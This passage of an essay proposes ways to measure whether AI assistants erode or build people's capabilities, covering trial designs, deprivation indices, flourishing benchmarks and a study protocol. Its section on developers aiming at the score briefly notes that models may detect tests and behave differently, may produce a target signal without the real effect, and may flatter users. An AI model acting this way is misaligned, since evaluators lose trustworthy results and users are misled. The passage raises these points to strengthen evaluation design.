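Near-universal use causes a different problem, because many people in the comparison group will use AI anyway. If 90% of those offered an assistant use one, and so do 60% of the others, the offer changed the behavior of only 30 people in every 100. If the offer affected scores only through use, an average difference of 3 points between the groups would then mean an average effect of about 10 points on the people whose use changed (3 ÷ 0.3). This comparison can't measure the effect on people who would have used an assistant without the offer.

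*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) calls for trials in which one group actually abstains from AI. Software that blocks AI services can come close to this, though with habitual users such a trial measures the effect of stopping.

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the assistant, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Ruan and colleagues suggest this design for an imaginary company that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. People may be less likely to drop out if they know they will get the assistant later, but staff who dislike it may resign, and researchers would have to trace them. Waiting offices may also start using other AI tools on their own. The main weakness is that the comparison ends when the last office gets access, so a twelve-month rollout could miss much of a loss that develops as slowly as the one among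 Chinese students.

Researchers can also survey and test the same people repeatedly, without controlling who uses AI. If someone drops out, their earlier answers show whether they were already struggling, and researchers can give extra weight to similar people who stayed. This weighting fails if the person left because of something that happened after their last survey, such as an eviction. Where nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare light users with heavy ones, or each person with their earlier self, but these comparisons can't establish that the assistant caused the difference. Repeated surveys and tests are most useful inside a randomised trial, where they show when a gain or loss began.

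### Counting deprivations

Even with a fair comparison, results for many people and several capabilities are hard to take in, so it is tempting to combine them. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised the best-known way of doing this for poverty, and the United Nations uses a version of it to compare countries. It needs a threshold for each dimension and a cutoff for the number of dimensions in which a person must be deprived to count as deprived overall. The index is

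*M*₀ = *H* × *A*

where *H* is the share of people who are deprived overall, and *A* is the average share of dimensions in which those people are deprived.

Applying it to assistants requires some invention. Suppose a study gives equal weight to four dimensions: feeling secure, understanding one's own affairs, being able to write a letter unaided, and having people to turn to. It counts someone as deprived overall if she is below the threshold in at least two. The five users below include Ines, the nurse who became a baker, and the clerk with dyslexia.

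| User | Deprived at the start | Number | Deprived a year later | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Joan | Security | 1 | Understanding, people | 2 |
| Tomas | Understanding, people | 2 | People | 1 |
| Nadia | Security, understanding, people | 3 | Security, writing, people | 3 |
| The clerk | Security, writing | 2 | Writing | 1 |

At the start, Tomas, Nadia and the clerk are deprived overall, so *H* = 3/5 = 0.6. Together they are deprived in 7 of a possible 12 dimensions, so *A* = 7/12 ≈ 0.58 and *M*₀ = 0.35. A year later, only Joan and Nadia are deprived overall. *H* falls to 2/5 = 0.4, *A* rises to 5/8 = 0.625, and *M*₀ falls to 0.25.

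The index has improved by more than a quarter, although Joan has become deprived. The improvement also depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of one deprivation, *M*₀ would fall only from 0.40 to 0.35, and with a cutoff of three, it would stay at 0.15. Nadia still has three deprivations because she has learned her rights as a tenant but can no longer write her own letters.

A defender of the index would answer that nobody should publish the total alone, because analysts can break it down by dimension. Here, a lack of people to turn to accounts for two of the seven counted deprivations at the start and two of the five a year later, so support has not improved. A reader who saw this breakdown would be led to the right question about Joan's accountant, but someone who sees only the fall from 0.35 to 0.25 has no reason to ask it.

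### Dominance and separate floors

A dominance rule counts a change as an improvement only if something has risen and nothing has fallen, so it avoids trading one person's or one capability's loss against another's gain. By this rule, Tomas and the clerk are better off and Ines is unchanged. The rule gives no verdict on Nadia or on Joan, who has gained security but lost understanding and support.

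This describes Joan accurately, but the rule gives fewer verdicts as the list of capabilities grows. If each capability were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all four would move in the same direction for one person in eight. With Nussbaum's ten capabilities, that would happen for about one person in 500.

Researchers can reach a verdict more often if they set a separate minimum for each capability and report everyone who falls below one, whatever else she has gained. Doyal and Gough support this approach with their view that meeting one need more fully does not make up for a shortage in another. The thresholds in London and Heidari's model support it too. Joan's new sense of security would count as a gain, but it would not cancel her loss of understanding.

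Some people will fall below a floor for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as illness, so researchers need the comparison group here too. Suppose that, among people who began above the floor for understanding, 12% of assistant users and 8% of the comparison group end up below it. The assistant has then caused at least 4 in every hundred of these users to fall below the floor, and more if it also kept others from falling. Counting people who fall below a floor misses losses that happen above it, so a study should also report average changes in each capability.

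Ruan and colleagues combine floors with a single score. They add up six kinds of well-being, from physical to "planetary", with weights that society is supposed to choose, and divide the change by the resources spent to get a "Return on Flourishing". They would approve an AI system only if it passes five tests:

1. The return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand.
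3. No affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other weights, measures and time spans.
5. The system does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

In one example, a project raises a company's output by 15% and cuts its errors by 12%, but staff lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The project does not pass automatically, and the company has to redesign it.

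The five tests are more useful than the ratio, which favours cheap options. An assistant that costs £20 and raises someone's well-being by 0.01 has twice the return per pound of a £400 language class that raises it by 0.1, although the class does ten times as much good. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the weights or tried the framework in the field.

### Single scores for flourishing

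The Flourishing AI Benchmark is the best-known attempt to score AI models against a whole account of the good life. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) asked 28 models 1,229 questions and scored the answers on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions had a correct answer, and many of these came from existing exams. AI judges acting as experts marked the rest, and also gave credit when, for instance, an answer about retirement savings mentioned the importance of talking to one's family.

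OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, against a target of 90 that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Its scores ranged from 88 for finances to 43 for faith. The researchers combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so that strength in one dimension could not hide weakness in another. Despite o3's very low score for faith, this method lowered its overall score by less than two points compared with the ordinary average of 73. High scores can still make up for low ones in a geometric mean, and this is hard only when a score is close to zero. For example, someone whose understanding fell from 40 to 20 while her security rose from 40 to 80 would have the same combined score as before.

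The judging criteria affect the verdict even more than the formula does. A later version of the benchmark cut the questions to 807 and changed the balance between dimensions, and o3 then scored 84. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) kept those questions but had the judges apply Christian criteria, and o3 fell to 67. The average for 20 models dropped from 78 to 61, and their average on the faith dimension dropped from 79 to 48. One typical answer advised a person hurt by a friend to try journaling and therapy, and presented forgiveness as good for the one who forgives. It lost marks for treating forgiveness as a way of coping, when the judges wanted it grounded in Scripture. The ranking also changed, with two Grok models leading under the general criteria and a Qwen model leading under the Christian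 ones.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that changing only the weights could reorder models on ImpactBench. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second at avoiding harmful behaviour when every conversation had equal weight, and fourth when every source benchmark did. The public website gives the model a B− overall, but a D− for promoting agency and an F for promoting learning. The B− would badly mislead parents choosing an assistant for a child's homework.

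All these scores describe what models write. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that researchers must follow people over time to learn whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent, and that studies should track autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience as well as mood. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes following up with volunteers days or weeks after a conversation, using both established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and outcomes specific to the decision. The specific outcomes are the better measure, because a life satisfaction scale can miss a loss that the person has adapted to.

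### Who sets the list and the floors

The Flourishing AI Benchmark extends a framework by the Harvard scholar Tyler VanderWeele, who treated religious community as one route to flourishing rather than a component of it. The benchmark added faith as a component, drawing on research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture. That decision led to o3's weakest score.

Nussbaum would start from her ten capabilities, and Sen would leave the choice of capabilities to public reasoning. In *Critiques and Debates* (2017), Ingrid Robeyns brings their positions closer by distinguishing the capability approach in general from particular uses of it. No single list could suit every use. On her reading, Sen does not object to choosing capabilities for a particular purpose, but he wants the people affected to have a say. A list for assessing AI assistants could therefore differ from Nussbaum's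 without contradicting her, since hers sets out what governments owe their citizens.

Doyal and Gough want both expert knowledge and the experience of the people concerned. In *Definition of equality and framework for measurement*, Burchardt and Vizard (2007) describe a British exercise that came close to this and had Gough on its steering group. They drew up a core list from international human rights agreements, then used workshops and interviews to ask nearly 100 people what someone needs in order to flourish. Participants largely agreed with the core list and added items such as creativity and being able to hope for the future. They did not support including the freedom to join a trade union, but it stayed because the public could add to the core list and refine it but not remove anything.

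Sen might object that this is public reasoning with the conclusion partly fixed. But the rule protects minorities, since a hundred people in a few workshops could easily vote to remove something that matters greatly to someone who wasn't there. A panel on AI assistants could start with the components of informed choice and add to them. It should include people who don't use AI, since other people's use can affect them too. It would also face hard cases, such as whether the clerk with dyslexia should count as deprived because he can't write unaided, even though he has a reliable way to write.

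Some organisations for ethnic minorities and religious groups worried that a minimum threshold would stigmatise people below it. Burchardt and Vizard respond that a shortfall signals a failure of society, not of the person. They also refuse to merge their ten domains into one index, and propose instead to report one or more informative figures from each as a "spotlight", with other figures that change from year to year. The changing figures would suit assessments of assistants well, because a developer would not know which ones next year's report will feature.

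### The charge of paternalism

The widower might reasonably object that it is nobody else's business whether he can still choose a savings account. He seems to score lower on a measure that sets minimum levels of capability because he lives as he likes.

The capability approach partly answers this by measuring whether he could choose, not whether he does. Anderson and colleagues add a second answer for assistants that try to serve people's long-term interests. They would offer such an assistant only to people who ask for it, and let each user decide whether it should act as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise distinguish guidance a user has authorised from goals somebody else has set for him.

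If users knowingly gave up a skill, their consent answers most of the objection that the assistant eroded it, but less of the objection that the measure is paternalistic. If a regulator penalised developers whenever users fell below a floor, developers might force lessons on people who had knowingly chosen to delegate. A study can reduce that risk by separately reporting the results of users who said beforehand that they did not mind losing the skill. It should not leave these users out, because their wishes may change and other people may depend on the skill. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels steer people even when a choice is formally open.

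Measurement also intrudes on people's privacy, because finding out whether someone has anyone to turn to means asking about their friends, and perhaps asking the friends too. Anderson and colleagues reply that outcome data should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already shape people's lives by training on engagement, which nobody audits. This is a fair comparison with current practice, but it also suggests that the company selling the assistant should not hold the data.

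### Developers who aim at the score

Any measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Anderson and colleagues explain that this danger is acute here because effects on a person's life appear late and are hard to observe. Developers therefore train on signals they can collect quickly, and a model can become very good at producing the signal without the effect. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest short-term signs that might predict long-term growth, such as a user's immediate sense of competence. These would be useful for research but risky as training targets, since flattery can also make people feel competent.

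Models may also behave differently during testing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users convincing, but could not determine whether the models detected the test.

The way an index is calculated creates incentives for developers. In the example of the five users, reducing Tomas's deprivations from two to one takes him below the cutoff and lowers *M*₀ by 0.10, while reducing Nadia's from three to two lowers it by only 0.05. A developer who wanted a better score would therefore help people near the cutoff first and the worst off last. Increasing Ines's deprivations from none to one would not change the score.

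Testing people instead of transcripts is the best defence against developers manipulating the results. A developer can train a model to add a phrase that pleases a grader, but the main way to help thousands of users explain letters they have never seen is to help them understand letters. An independent body would have to choose the users, write new letters for each round and keep the letters secret. A developer could still raise its average by discouraging people who struggle from using the assistant, so the body should follow everyone who was offered it, including those who stopped using it.

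### A study protocol

The design below puts these methods together for one part of life, official letters and household money. It is a proposal with invented targets.

Researchers would recruit 6,200 adults who handle their letters and money without an assistant, whether or not they use AI for other things. They would include recent migrants and people who read with difficulty. Suppose 10% of people would fall below a given floor without the assistant and 15% with it. The study would need about 975 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using a strict test because there are four floors. If a third of the comparison group starts using an assistant anyway, the difference shrinks and the number needed rises to about 2,300. Allowing for a quarter to drop out raises it to about 3,100 per group, or 6,200 in total.

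A random half of the participants would get a free assistant account and an hour's introduction, while the other half, the comparison group, would carry on as they do now and get the account after two years. Everyone would keep a diary for one week each quarter, recording whom or what they consulted. If recruiters could not find enough people who don't already use an assistant, they could pay existing users to stop, but the study would then measure the effect of stopping rather than starting.

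Before recruitment, a panel of users, non-users and professional advisers would set a minimum level for each of four capabilities: feeling secure, understanding one's affairs, handling a letter unaided, and having people to turn to.

**Waves and instruments.**

| When | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Start | Test everyone unaided on real letters; ask which skills they want to keep; record their five ICECAP-A answers separately; ask whom they could turn to |
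| 6, 12 and 18 months | Repeat this with new letters; have people predict their scores first; test the assistant group with the assistant as well |
| 24 months | Repeat everything; give those who fell below the floor for unaided letters an afternoon's practice and a second test; check six possible options for each of 300 people per group |

Repeated tests also give participants practice, which could hide a loss of skill, so a random quarter of each group would take only the first and last tests. Developers will probably replace the model several times in two years, so researchers would record each version, and the result would describe the effect of access to a changing product.

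For each floor, researchers would compare how many people in each group had fallen below it and risen above it. They would report erosion if clearly more assistant users had fallen below it, and no serious erosion only if the data ruled out a difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. They would call any other result unresolved. If assistant users had gained security but lost understanding, the researchers would publish both results without averaging them.

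**Stopping rule.** An independent board would review the results after each of the middle waves. It would end the trial early if more assistant users than other participants had fallen below a floor and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand trials, a standard that many medical trials use. It would not stop early for favorable results, because losses may take two years to appear. If a test showed that a participant was about to miss a deadline and could lose her home as a result, she would get a human adviser the same day, but the researchers would still count her as having fallen below the floor.
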